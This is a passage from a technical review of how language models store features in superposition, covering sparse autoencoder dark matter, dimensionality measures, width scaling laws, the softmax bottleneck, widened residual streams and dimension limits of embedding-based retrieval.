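A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlaps with that feature by only 0.02, so a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Concept detection still matched normal training in at least one setting, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will fit any given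 concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders. Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. For example, Makelov and colleagues found that frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained dictionaries on a task that required changing a model's behaviour by editing only a few latents.

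### What the dictionaries leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter". Longer dictionaries reduce it, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the formula

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has derived it from superposition or shown that every method must face it.

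The part of an activation vector that a dictionary fails to reconstruct has some structure. Larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same texts as smaller ones, and a linear function of the activation vector can predict part of the error.

The unexplained share of variance also doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping it for the same component of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector instead did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and nobody has yet replicated the result.

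Some features may span more than one dimension. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and so do the months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer's activations. Counting the latents in a dictionary with one latent per day would give seven features, but the model may have a single two-dimensional feature.

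Curved features can inflate the count further. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B covered such features with overlapping local latents, which far outnumbered the dimensions the features occupied. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Prieto and colleagues showed in toy networks that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle of months, which is another possible explanation for the circles.

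### What still supports superposition

Most of these failures are failures of the dictionaries, not the models. For example, absorption occurred above even though the two features were perpendicular, so it is not evidence for or against superposition.

Superposition in a language model is clearest at the input. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so the token embeddings must overlap. A decoder that picks the nearest embedding can still identify every token, as long as no two embeddings are identical. This meets both conditions of the definition in the first section, and is the easiest possible case because only one token is active in each vector.

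The evidence is less direct in the middle layers. There were about 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. If only one in a hundred stood for a separate feature, there would be 120,000 features. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but even large models have widths in the tens of thousands. This makes superposition plausible, but nobody has measured what fraction of the latents are separate features, and combinations of a few features can specify many concepts.

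Controls show that dictionaries pick up what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games. Using only latents that were precise on other games, they reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the transformer. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the information about the board. A direct test of superposition would need more independently verified features than the layer has dimensions, all readable by a single decoder.

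### Estimating capacity from token embeddings

Guha tried to estimate capacity without identifying individual features. The formula for the number of nearly perpendicular directions needs a tolerance ε, which Guha estimated from the cosine similarities between all pairs of a model's token embeddings. Most pairs are unrelated and have similarities near 0, but a tail of higher values contains related pairs such as "cat" and "cats". Guha set ε at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations, as a rough boundary between the unrelated pairs and the tail.

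Dozens of models fell into two groups. In one, mostly narrower models, ε was above 0.2, often because even the average pair had a clearly positive similarity. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them at the output. Guha considers the capacity formula meaningless for this group. In the other group, ε was below 0.1, and the formula gave results like these:

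| Model | Width d | Estimated ε | Estimated number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 120 billion |

The two 70B models have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million, because ε is squared inside an exponential. Guha therefore calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends them only for comparing models. He also describes the step from token embeddings to features as a hypothesis.

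The estimate of ε has a further problem. Guha fitted the capacity formula to the *largest* overlap in a set of directions, but the estimate is the mean plus two standard deviations, which many pairs exceed. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, about 12 million of the 512 million token pairs in Llama 2 7B would be above it, so the embeddings themselves would break the limit that the formula assumes.

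The estimate also reflects the geometry of random vectors. Random embeddings would give an ε of about 2/√d, which is 0.031 at d = 4,096 and 0.022 at d = 8,192, even though an untrained model has not learned any tolerance. Guha found that ε tends to be lower in wider models and suggests that they may favour reliable reading over raw capacity. At least part of this trend could arise because random overlaps shrink as the width grows.

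### Does low overlap show careful packing?

If training arranged a model's features efficiently, their interference might be close to the theoretical minimum. Borobia and colleagues tested this on 40 published matrices from five model families: 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices that carry neuron outputs back to the residual stream. For each matrix, they divided the average squared interference that remains with the best linear readout by the minimum for that number of directions and dimensions.

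As in the small networks, random directions scored very close to the minimum, between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 matrices scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so they had more interference than random directions.

The reason is that this ratio depends only on how evenly the directions share the available dimensions. Each of the m directions has a *leverage* h between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to d. The ratio is

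d/(m(m − d)) · (1/h₁ + … + 1/hₘ − m)

which equals 1 exactly when all the leverages are the same. Suppose four features share a plane. If two lie along each axis, every leverage is 1/2 and the ratio is 2/8 · (8 − 4) = 1. If three lie along one axis and the fourth has the other to itself, the leverages are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the ratio is 2/8 · (10 − 4) = 1.5.

The first arrangement minimises interference, but no decoder can distinguish the two features that share an axis, so a score near 1 is not evidence that the packing is optimised.

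The higher scores seem to reflect something the models learned. Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M with others trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of that model. In all ten layers, the dictionaries for the random copy scored closer to the minimum, at 1.0038 to 1.0065. This evidence comes from one pair of models, and dictionaries are imperfect estimates of a model's features. The result fits the toy experiments in which related words shared a region of the space, where some of the extra overlap helped.

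### How many dimensions do activations occupy?

Activation vectors with 4,096 entries could vary mainly along a few directions, leaving much of the width unused. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give very different results for the same data. Suppose the vectors vary along 101 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 100 along one of them and 1 along each of the others.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
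|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Sum of variances)² / sum of squared variances | 4 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each direction's share of the summed square roots of the variances | 89 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | Count from the largest variance down | 99 |

(The version of effective rank here comes from *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026).)

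The participation ratio is often small in trained models. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applied it to the energy of individual neurons in a 2-billion-parameter model with the same width in every layer. By about the tenth layer, the ratio was below 5% of the width. A model of similar size with layers of different widths had about 1,000 effective dimensions in its middle layers.

The third measure varies with depth. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applied it to 58 models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and found that most used more dimensions in their middle layers than near the input or output. The pattern was almost the same for English and Chinese text.

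Wider models do not always have more effective dimensions. Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. For each model, Guda built a region of the activation space, starting with the direction that the output layer uses for the token the model is about to predict and adding the main directions in which activations differed between prompts. For prompts with one-word answers, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the model's width. It was larger for more varied prompts.

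But variance is a poor guide to how much a model uses a direction. When Guda disturbed the thousands of directions with little variance, the models could no longer generate text properly. Rare features also have tiny variances, as the section on decoders showed, so they barely affect the participation ratio, however important they are when they appear.

*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports the opposite trend with a different measure. It compared models with the same depth and training data but widths from 512 to 3,072. It measured effective dimension using both the activations and the gradients, which describe how changes in the activations would affect the loss. This dimension tended to rise with width. Both findings can be true because the earlier one concerns variation between a chosen set of prompts, while this one concerns what matters for the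 training loss.

### Intrinsic dimension

*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of degrees of freedom in a set of points. A curved surface in a room has an intrinsic dimension of two, although each point on it has three coordinates. Estimators usually work from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly through a D-dimensional region, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^D, so the radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/D) to double the number of neighbours. That factor is 2 for a line and 1.035 for 20 dimensions.

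Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are much lower than the models' widths. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak of about 19 to 22 in each of six models, whose widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also found values far below the width in models wider than 3,500, with a peak in the middle layers.

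These numbers need care. For 1,000 dimensions the factor above is 1.0007, which is hard to distinguish from the factor for 500. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators fall far short when the true dimension is high. They also prove that the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, because a layer cannot create degrees of freedom that its input lacks. Yet the estimates do rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and other models. (In a transformer, the proof most clearly applies to all token positions together, since a single position can gain degrees of freedom from the others.)

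The estimated intrinsic dimension also depends on the choice of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but the order reversed when they used 25 different words of each type, with 400 examples per word. Activation vectors for the same word cluster together, so if a sample has many examples of a few words, a point's neighbours are all the same word and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. The estimate describes the spread of the vocabulary when the sample has few examples of many words. With 10,000 examples and 128 neighbours, the shift from context to vocabulary begins at about 78 different words.

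Even when measured accurately, intrinsic dimension is closer to a measure of k, the number of features active at once, than of m, the total number of features, or of the width in use. If ten out of a million features are active and their strengths vary freely, the activation vectors near any one input have ten degrees of freedom. Other inputs activate other sets of ten, so the vectors for all inputs together can span all d dimensions. A model with very many features and few active at once should therefore have a low intrinsic dimension.

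## Do wider language models perform better because they have more room?

Wider language models usually predict text better, but they also have more parameters and do more computation, so better performance alone does not show that the extra room helps. In theory, width itself could help because features interfere less in a wider model and because a narrow output layer limits what a model can predict or learn. Experiments that widen part of a model with little extra computation have improved performance, but by much less than enlarging the whole model does.

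### What else grows with width

Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters and the computation per token, because most weight matrices grow with the square of the width. Developers usually add layers at the same time. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how performance changes with size. They found that the number of parameters grew in proportion to the width raised to the power 2.52, so doubling the width came with about 5.7 times as many parameters.

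Researchers usually measure performance by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0.69 if q is always 1/2, and 4.6 if it is always 1/100. *Scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common form is

loss = A/N^a + B/T^b + E

where T is the number of training tokens, E reflects the unpredictability of text itself, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because N and d rise together in most model families, we can rewrite a law about parameters as a law about width. The curve itself doesn't tell us which of the two matters.

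### Interference as an explanation of scaling laws

Liu and colleagues proposed that much of the loss in language models comes from interference. They started from the small network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and then rebuilds it. Most of their networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and widths up to 1,024. On average, one feature was active at a time, and some features were active more often than others.

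Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how much superposition the networks learned. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature direction slightly at each training step, so a feature keeps its direction only if storing it reduces the loss enough. With enough decay, the networks stored about d features and dropped the rest. They also tried a negative version that pushed the length of every direction towards 1, and networks trained this way stored all the features, including the rare ones.

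The loss fell with width for a different reason in each case. Without superposition, almost all the loss comes from dropped features, so it is proportional to their total frequency. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. The total frequency of all features after the first d is then roughly proportional to 1/d^(α − 1). At α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 29%. Without superposition, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

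With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. The squared error that one active feature causes in the reading of another is proportional to their squared overlap, which averages 1/d for random directions in d dimensions. If the number of features is fixed, the total squared error is therefore also proportional to 1/d.

A negative constant and the ReLU remove part of this error. But the best constant shrinks along with the overlaps, so the loss should still fall roughly as 1/d. This is an argument about typical sizes, since Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best directions exactly. Their larger networks agreed with it. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 when the feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law and in a straight line. Changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not the exponent. (Guo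 and colleagues later found that the 1/d law holds only above a critical width, which their formula puts at about 7 for the networks with 1,000 features, leaving out a constant factor.)

The exponent does change when a few features are far more common than the rest. In the trained networks, the more frequent features had overlaps that were all close to 1/√d, near the Welch bound. Only about d²/2 features can have such even overlaps. If we assume that these features add almost nothing to the loss, what remains is proportional to the total frequency of the features after the first d²/2, which gives

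loss ∝ 1/d^(2(α − 1))

This falls faster than 1/d once α is above 1.5. The measured exponents stayed near 1 for less skewed frequencies and rose roughly in line with the formula for more skewed ones.

### Width and loss in open language models

Liu and colleagues then measured the losses of models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) on four text datasets. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

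loss = C/d^a + c

with the same C and a for every model, but a separate constant c for each combination of family and dataset. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size.

To connect this result to superposition, they treated each token as a feature and its weights in the output layer as that feature's direction. The squared overlap between directions averaged roughly 1/d, though with a lot of scatter. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, which is in the range where the small networks had an exponent near 1.

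Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy depends on overlaps in a similar way to the squared error of the small networks. A model converts each token's score x into a probability proportional to e^x, which is about 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. Positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel in the x terms, leaving the squared overlaps.

The fit is still weak evidence for interference. In the Chinchilla models, the part of the loss that depends on size is proportional to 1/N^0.35. Since N is proportional to d^2.52, that part is also proportional to 1/d^0.88. Liu and colleagues present this exponent as further agreement with their theory, but a theory based only on the number of parameters would give the same one. They acknowledge that depth contributes too, and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth are about equal in well-designed models.

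The overlaps don't settle the question either, because an untrained output layer with random directions would show the same trend. A 1/d law could also come from averaging rather than interference. If many neurons estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to their number. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation less relevant to language models because it assumes more neurons than the task requires.

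Tokens are also only a proxy for features. The output layer is the only layer where researchers can list every direction and know what it represents, but the middle layers could have more features, arranged differently.

The theory predicts that the loss from limited width should disappear once a model has as many dimensions as features. If tokens were the only features, this would happen when the width reached the vocabulary size. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, so even that model is far too narrow to test the prediction.

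### The softmax bottleneck

The second theory concerns only the output layer. For each token in the vocabulary, this layer has a list of d weights, w. The token's score is the dot product w·h, where h is the final activation vector. The *softmax* function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of a token's probability is therefore

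ln p = w·h − ln Z

Imagine a table of these logarithms with one row for each possible context (the text so far) and one column for each token. The width limits the table's rank, which is the number of independent lists needed to build all its rows:

1. The scores in each row are a weighted sum of the same d lists. The first list has the first weight of every token, the second has the second weight, and so on. The entries of h say how much of each list to add, so the table of scores has rank at most d.
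2. ln Z is the same for every token in a row. Subtracting it requires at most one more list, in which every entry is 1.
3. The table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1.

If the table for real language has a higher rank, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however good its other layers are. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) presented this result and the hypothesis that natural language has a high rank.

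The limit is easiest to see at d = 1. Suppose token A is twice as likely as B in one context, and B is twice as likely as C. Then A's score exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds C's, so the three tokens' weights must also be evenly spaced. In every other context, the ratio of A's probability to B's therefore equals the ratio of B's to C's, so B can never be the most likely of the three.

Two dimensions are enough to remove that problem. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a model of width 2 can give the most likely token in any context almost exactly the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. One way is to space the token directions evenly around a circle and point h at the most likely token. If h has length 0, all V tokens have probability 1/V. Lengthening h raises the most likely token's probability towards 1, so some length gives the correct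 value. This is impractical, because with 50,000 tokens h would need a length of about 100 million to give one token a probability of 1/2.

At realistic widths, the softmax bottleneck may mainly restrict the probabilities of less likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) show that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models.

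Earlier evidence had suggested that a narrow output layer hurts small models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate versions from training. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss began to rise again late in training, and the final versions did about 8% worse than a scaling law fitted to larger models predicted. The last layer's activation vectors began to point in similar directions at about the time the loss began to rise, but this correlation does not show that the output layer was the cause.

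In a second, more direct experiment, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and trained new output layers with a restricted rank. Performance was noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. They also built tables of next-token probabilities from short sequences in real text. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 was enough to halve the error in approximating such a table, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. However, a poor approximation of the table often did little harm to the loss, so a model's width need not match the ranks needed to approximate it well.

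### Does the output layer slow down training?

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck affects training more than it affects what the model can express. Training relies on *gradients*, which measure how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The gradient for each token's score is that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. This gives one number per token, but the output layer reduces the gradient to d numbers when passing it back to the rest of the network. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to the output layer's d lists is lost.

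In models from five families, the part that disappeared had 95–99% of the gradient's length. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the square of the original length, so the surviving part has 14–31% of the original length rather than 1–5%. A random output layer with the width and vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B would preserve about 18% of the length.

To test whether the rank of the output layer matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same six transformer layers with a width of 4,096, and only the output layer's rank varied, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the lowest-rank model, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still improved the average test score by 0.55 points. Godey and Artzi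 consider the differences in model size too small to explain the gaps in performance.

The experiment is useful because it separates the effect of the output layer from the effect of the width of the rest of the network. However, a lower rank restricts both the predictions the model can express and the gradients that return from the output layer.

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated these effects in a model with 2.3 million parameters, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In one version, the output layer worked and learned normally, but the gradient it sent back had half the usual rank. This raised the loss by 0.059. Halving the rank of the output layer raised the loss by 0.180, about three times as much. At this scale, then, most of the increase in loss from a low-rank output layer did not come from the lower-rank gradient.

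Removing some of the gradient that normally reaches the earlier layers also doesn't show that restoring the missing part would help. Murugan tried several ways of sending extra information back to those layers, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The part that doesn't reach them is still useful for updating the output layer's own weights. When Murugan removed it from those updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

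The two papers also disagree about an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. Godey and Artzi found that a model of width 576 failed to learn it when the vocabulary was large, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in training. Murugan points out that these appearances came in sequences of 64, so the model saw each symbol in only about five sequences. In a variant where the model had to learn a fixed partner for each symbol, accuracy was 100% with 128 separate examples per symbol, but 27% with two sequences of 64 repetitions.

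Murugan's models are nearly a thousand times smaller than those of Godey and Artzi, so the effect of the gradient could differ in large models. The evidence does establish that a higher-rank output layer helps, most clearly at low ranks. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) introduces a design meant to reduce both possible problems by adding a second route for predictions and gradients.

### A wider residual stream with ordinary layers

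The residual stream carries information between layers, while the large weight matrices are inside the layers. It is therefore possible to widen the stream without widening the matrices. *Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes such a design:

1. Each token starts with an embedding several times as wide as the layers.
2. Before each block of computation, a small matrix compresses the wide stream to the normal width.
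3. The block does its usual work, and another small matrix spreads its output over the wide stream.
4. After the last layer, a linear map reduces the stream to the normal width again.

The output layer keeps its original width, so the limit on its rank doesn't change. Any gain must therefore come from something other than a looser softmax bottleneck.

The ByteDance team tested the design on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table shows the gains for a model that used 0.8 billion parameters per token, after training on 500 billion tokens.

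| Width of the residual stream | Reduction in loss | Gain in average test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 0.020 | 3.2 |
| 4 times normal | 0.028 | 3.5 |
| 8 times normal | 0.035 | 4.2 |

More than half of the reduction in loss came from the first doubling. A larger model that used 3.3 billion parameters per token needed 40% as many training tokens to reach the ordinary version's loss when its stream was 8 times as wide. The gap in loss between the two versions grew from 0.025 to 0.032 after 3 trillion tokens.

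Ordinary widening seems to help much more than widening only the residual stream. In the Chinchilla family, a doubling of width came with an increase from 1 billion to 5.7 billion parameters. Under the scaling law that Godey and colleagues fitted to the larger Pythia models, that increase lowers the loss by about 0.25. Doubling only the residual stream lowered it by 0.020. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but the more than tenfold gap suggests that most of the benefit comes from the extra parameters and computation or from the greater width inside the layers.

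The ByteDance design adds little arithmetic, but its wide vectors take up memory. The team estimates that a stream 1.5 times as wide needs about 8.8% more memory per layer for activations during training. The same formula gives 47% for a stream 8 times as wide. Moving wide vectors between chips and memory also takes time, so the team considers widths of 1.5 to 4 times normal more practical on current hardware.

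*Virtual Width Networks* attributes the gains to better memory across layers. At 8 times the width, the stream has 64 slots, each an eighth as wide as a layer, so it could hold compressed copies of the last 64 layers' outputs. An ordinary stream adds all these outputs together in the same d dimensions. Keeping them apart could also reduce interference between features, but the gains don't show this, because the experiments measured loss and accuracy rather than overlaps between features.

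The design gives layers more flexible connections as well as more room, and these connections may also improve performance. An earlier method, Frac-Connections, is a natural comparison because it divides an ordinary stream into parts and adds similar connections without widening the stream.

### Parallel residual streams

The ByteDance design generalises *hyper-connections*, introduced in 2024, which replace the residual stream with several parallel copies. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the copies and adds its output back to them in learned proportions. Between layers, a small matrix also mixes the copies. *Virtual Width Networks* reports that plain hyper-connections often make poor use of the added space because only a few adjustable weights control how each copy changes.

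Hyper-connections can also make training unstable. An ordinary residual stream passes its contents to the next layer unchanged, but repeated mixing can magnify them. If each of 60 layers made the stream 10% larger, it would end up about 300 times its original size. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek addressed this problem in *mHC* (2025), which also notes that plain hyper-connections move more data to and from memory.

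DeepSeek's solution is to require each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose two copies hold the values 4 and 0, and each new copy takes three-quarters of its value from its own old value and a quarter from the other's. The new values are 3 and 1. Their sum is still 4, and neither can exceed the larger original value. Both properties still hold after many such matrices, so mixing alone can't make the stream grow with depth.

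Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation these matrices require. DeepSeek's method adjusts the rows and columns in turn, 20 times for each matrix. *mHC-lite* (2026) avoids the repetition by taking a weighted average of all possible reorderings of the copies. There are 24 reorderings of four copies but 40,320 of eight, so the computation required grows quickly. *KromHC* (2026) instead builds each matrix as a product of smaller ones.

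DeepSeek adopted the constrained method in its V4 models. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes widening the residual stream as a separate way to scale a model that adds little computation, because the number of copies is much smaller than d. The method is therefore practical in large models, but we can't tell from its adoption how much of their performance comes from the wider stream.

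Researchers have recently begun to study what the copies do after training. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different copies different training objectives and studies how information moves through the layers. If the copies end up with different roles, the benefit may come more from organisation than from the number of features that fit.

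### More neurons with the same number of weights

The most direct test of interference comes from much smaller networks. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) increased the number of neurons in a layer while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. They split each neuron into two or more and divided its inputs among them. For instance, a neuron with 32 inputs becomes two neurons with 16 inputs each. Because the new neurons also need output weights, they removed the smallest weights until the total was the same as before.

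One task had 32 inputs, divided into eight groups of four. The network had to answer "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group were 1. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. With 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, it was right 99.4% of the time when the split kept each group's inputs together, and 88.7% when the split was random.

Even a random split can help because it reduces interference between groups more than it reduces the number of neurons that receive a whole group. Two groups can interfere within a neuron if it receives all eight of their inputs. After a random split into halves, a given new neuron has about a 1/256 chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number that receive all eight falls by a factor of 128. The expected number that receive all four inputs of one group falls by a factor of only 8. In a network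 this small, though, a random split would leave roughly 40% of the groups without any neuron that receives all four inputs, which may be why it did worse than the planned split.

Kong and colleagues also measured interference directly. As the number of neurons rose, features overlapped less and each feature's share of a dimension increased. Both changes correlated strongly with accuracy. Splitting generally helped most when there were many groups and few neurons, but with eight neurons the benefit levelled off beyond about 16 groups.

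More neurons also mean more nonlinear operations, which could themselves improve accuracy. The comparison between planned and random splits is therefore stronger evidence, since both networks had the same number of neurons and nonzero weights. But the planned split also gives the network information about the structure of the task, so the control is imperfect.

The same approach improved accuracy on image classification, including on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The wider layers had the same number of nonzero weights, but they still produce more activations, and the savings depend on hardware and software that can skip the zeros. Kong and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile because moving nonzero weights to and from memory often takes more resources than the arithmetic.

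In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with more neurons had a lower loss until neurons outnumbered features, after which extra neurons helped much less. But when the researchers tried to offset the extra computation of wider layers by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation.

The difference may come from how the networks became sparse. Kong and colleagues usually trained a dense network almost to completion before splitting its neurons, so the new neurons inherited useful weights. The networks in the 2022 study had fixed random connections. Neither study tested transformers, so it remains unclear whether language models would gain from having more neurons without more weights.

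## Does embedding dimension limit search by vectors?

Many search engines, and many chatbots that look things up, find documents by comparing embeddings. In *single-vector search*, a network turns each document into one vector in advance. When someone enters a query, a network turns it into a vector of the same width d. The system scores each document by taking the dot product of its vector with the query vector, then returns the documents with the highest scores. Most systems scale all vectors to length 1, so scores lie between −1 and 1.

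Let N be the number of documents and r the number that are relevant to a query. There are "N choose r" possible sets of r documents, and in a fully flexible system, each set would have a query vector that retrieves it. This resembles the problem in the section on decoders, with documents corresponding to features, relevant documents to active features, and the query vector to the activation vector. But search is easier in one respect, because a query vector can be any vector, while an activation vector has to be a sum of fixed directions.

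### A limit from packing

A lower limit on the width comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, which they revised in 2026. They require every relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, so that each score is at least γ away from a cut-off in the middle. This γ is the *margin*. If every set of r documents has a query vector that retrieves it with margin γ, then

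(N choose r) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof shows that the query vectors must keep their distance from one another:

1. Take two different sets, and pick a document from each that is not in the other. The first set's query scores the first document at least 2γ above the second. The other query does the reverse.
2. Adding these two facts shows that the difference between the query vectors has a dot product of at least 4γ with the difference between the document vectors. The document vectors have length 1, so their difference has length at most 2. The query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
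3. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the big ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so no more than that many can fit.

At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models, a million documents require a width of at least 12 for r = 2 and 52 for r = 10. For r = 1,000 the formula gives 3,296, more than most large search systems use.

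The formula gives only a minimum, so they also dropped the language model and adjusted the document and query vectors directly, trying to give every pair of documents a query that retrieved it. This failed at 10 documents with d = 4, at 47 with d = 12 and at 626 with d = 45. A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extrapolated to d = 4,096, about 90 times the largest dimension they tested, it reaches 250 million documents, which is fewer than a web search engine covers.

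### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two profiles are relevant to each query. All the relevant profiles come from a core of 46, because 46 profiles form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give every query a different pair.

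The usual score is *recall*, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. The table shows recall for the top 2 and the top 100, with each single-vector model at its full embedding dimension.

| System | Type | Width | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | Single-vector | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM 7B | Single-vector | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
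| Gemini Embed | Single-vector | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | Single-vector | 4,096 | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embed | Single-vector | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | Single-vector | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 128 per token | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Keyword matching | One axis per word | 85.7% | 93.6% |

Even when Weller and colleagues removed all but the 46 core profiles, the best single-vector model placed only 54% of the relevant profiles in its top two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. BM25, which matches keywords, scored 89% lower when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, and it then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

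They interpret the results as a sign that width limits these models, partly because recall fell when they truncated the vectors. Promptriever's recall at 100 dropped from 18.9% at 4,096 entries to 5.4% at 512. But truncating a vector also discards whatever the model stored in the removed entries, so this does not show that a model trained at 512 would do as badly.

### Five dimensions are enough, in principle

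When the vectors were optimised directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document core, and the real models had hundreds or thousands. The other 49,954 profiles hardly change the number of dimensions needed. They aren't relevant to any query, so one extra dimension could make them all score lower than the core documents.

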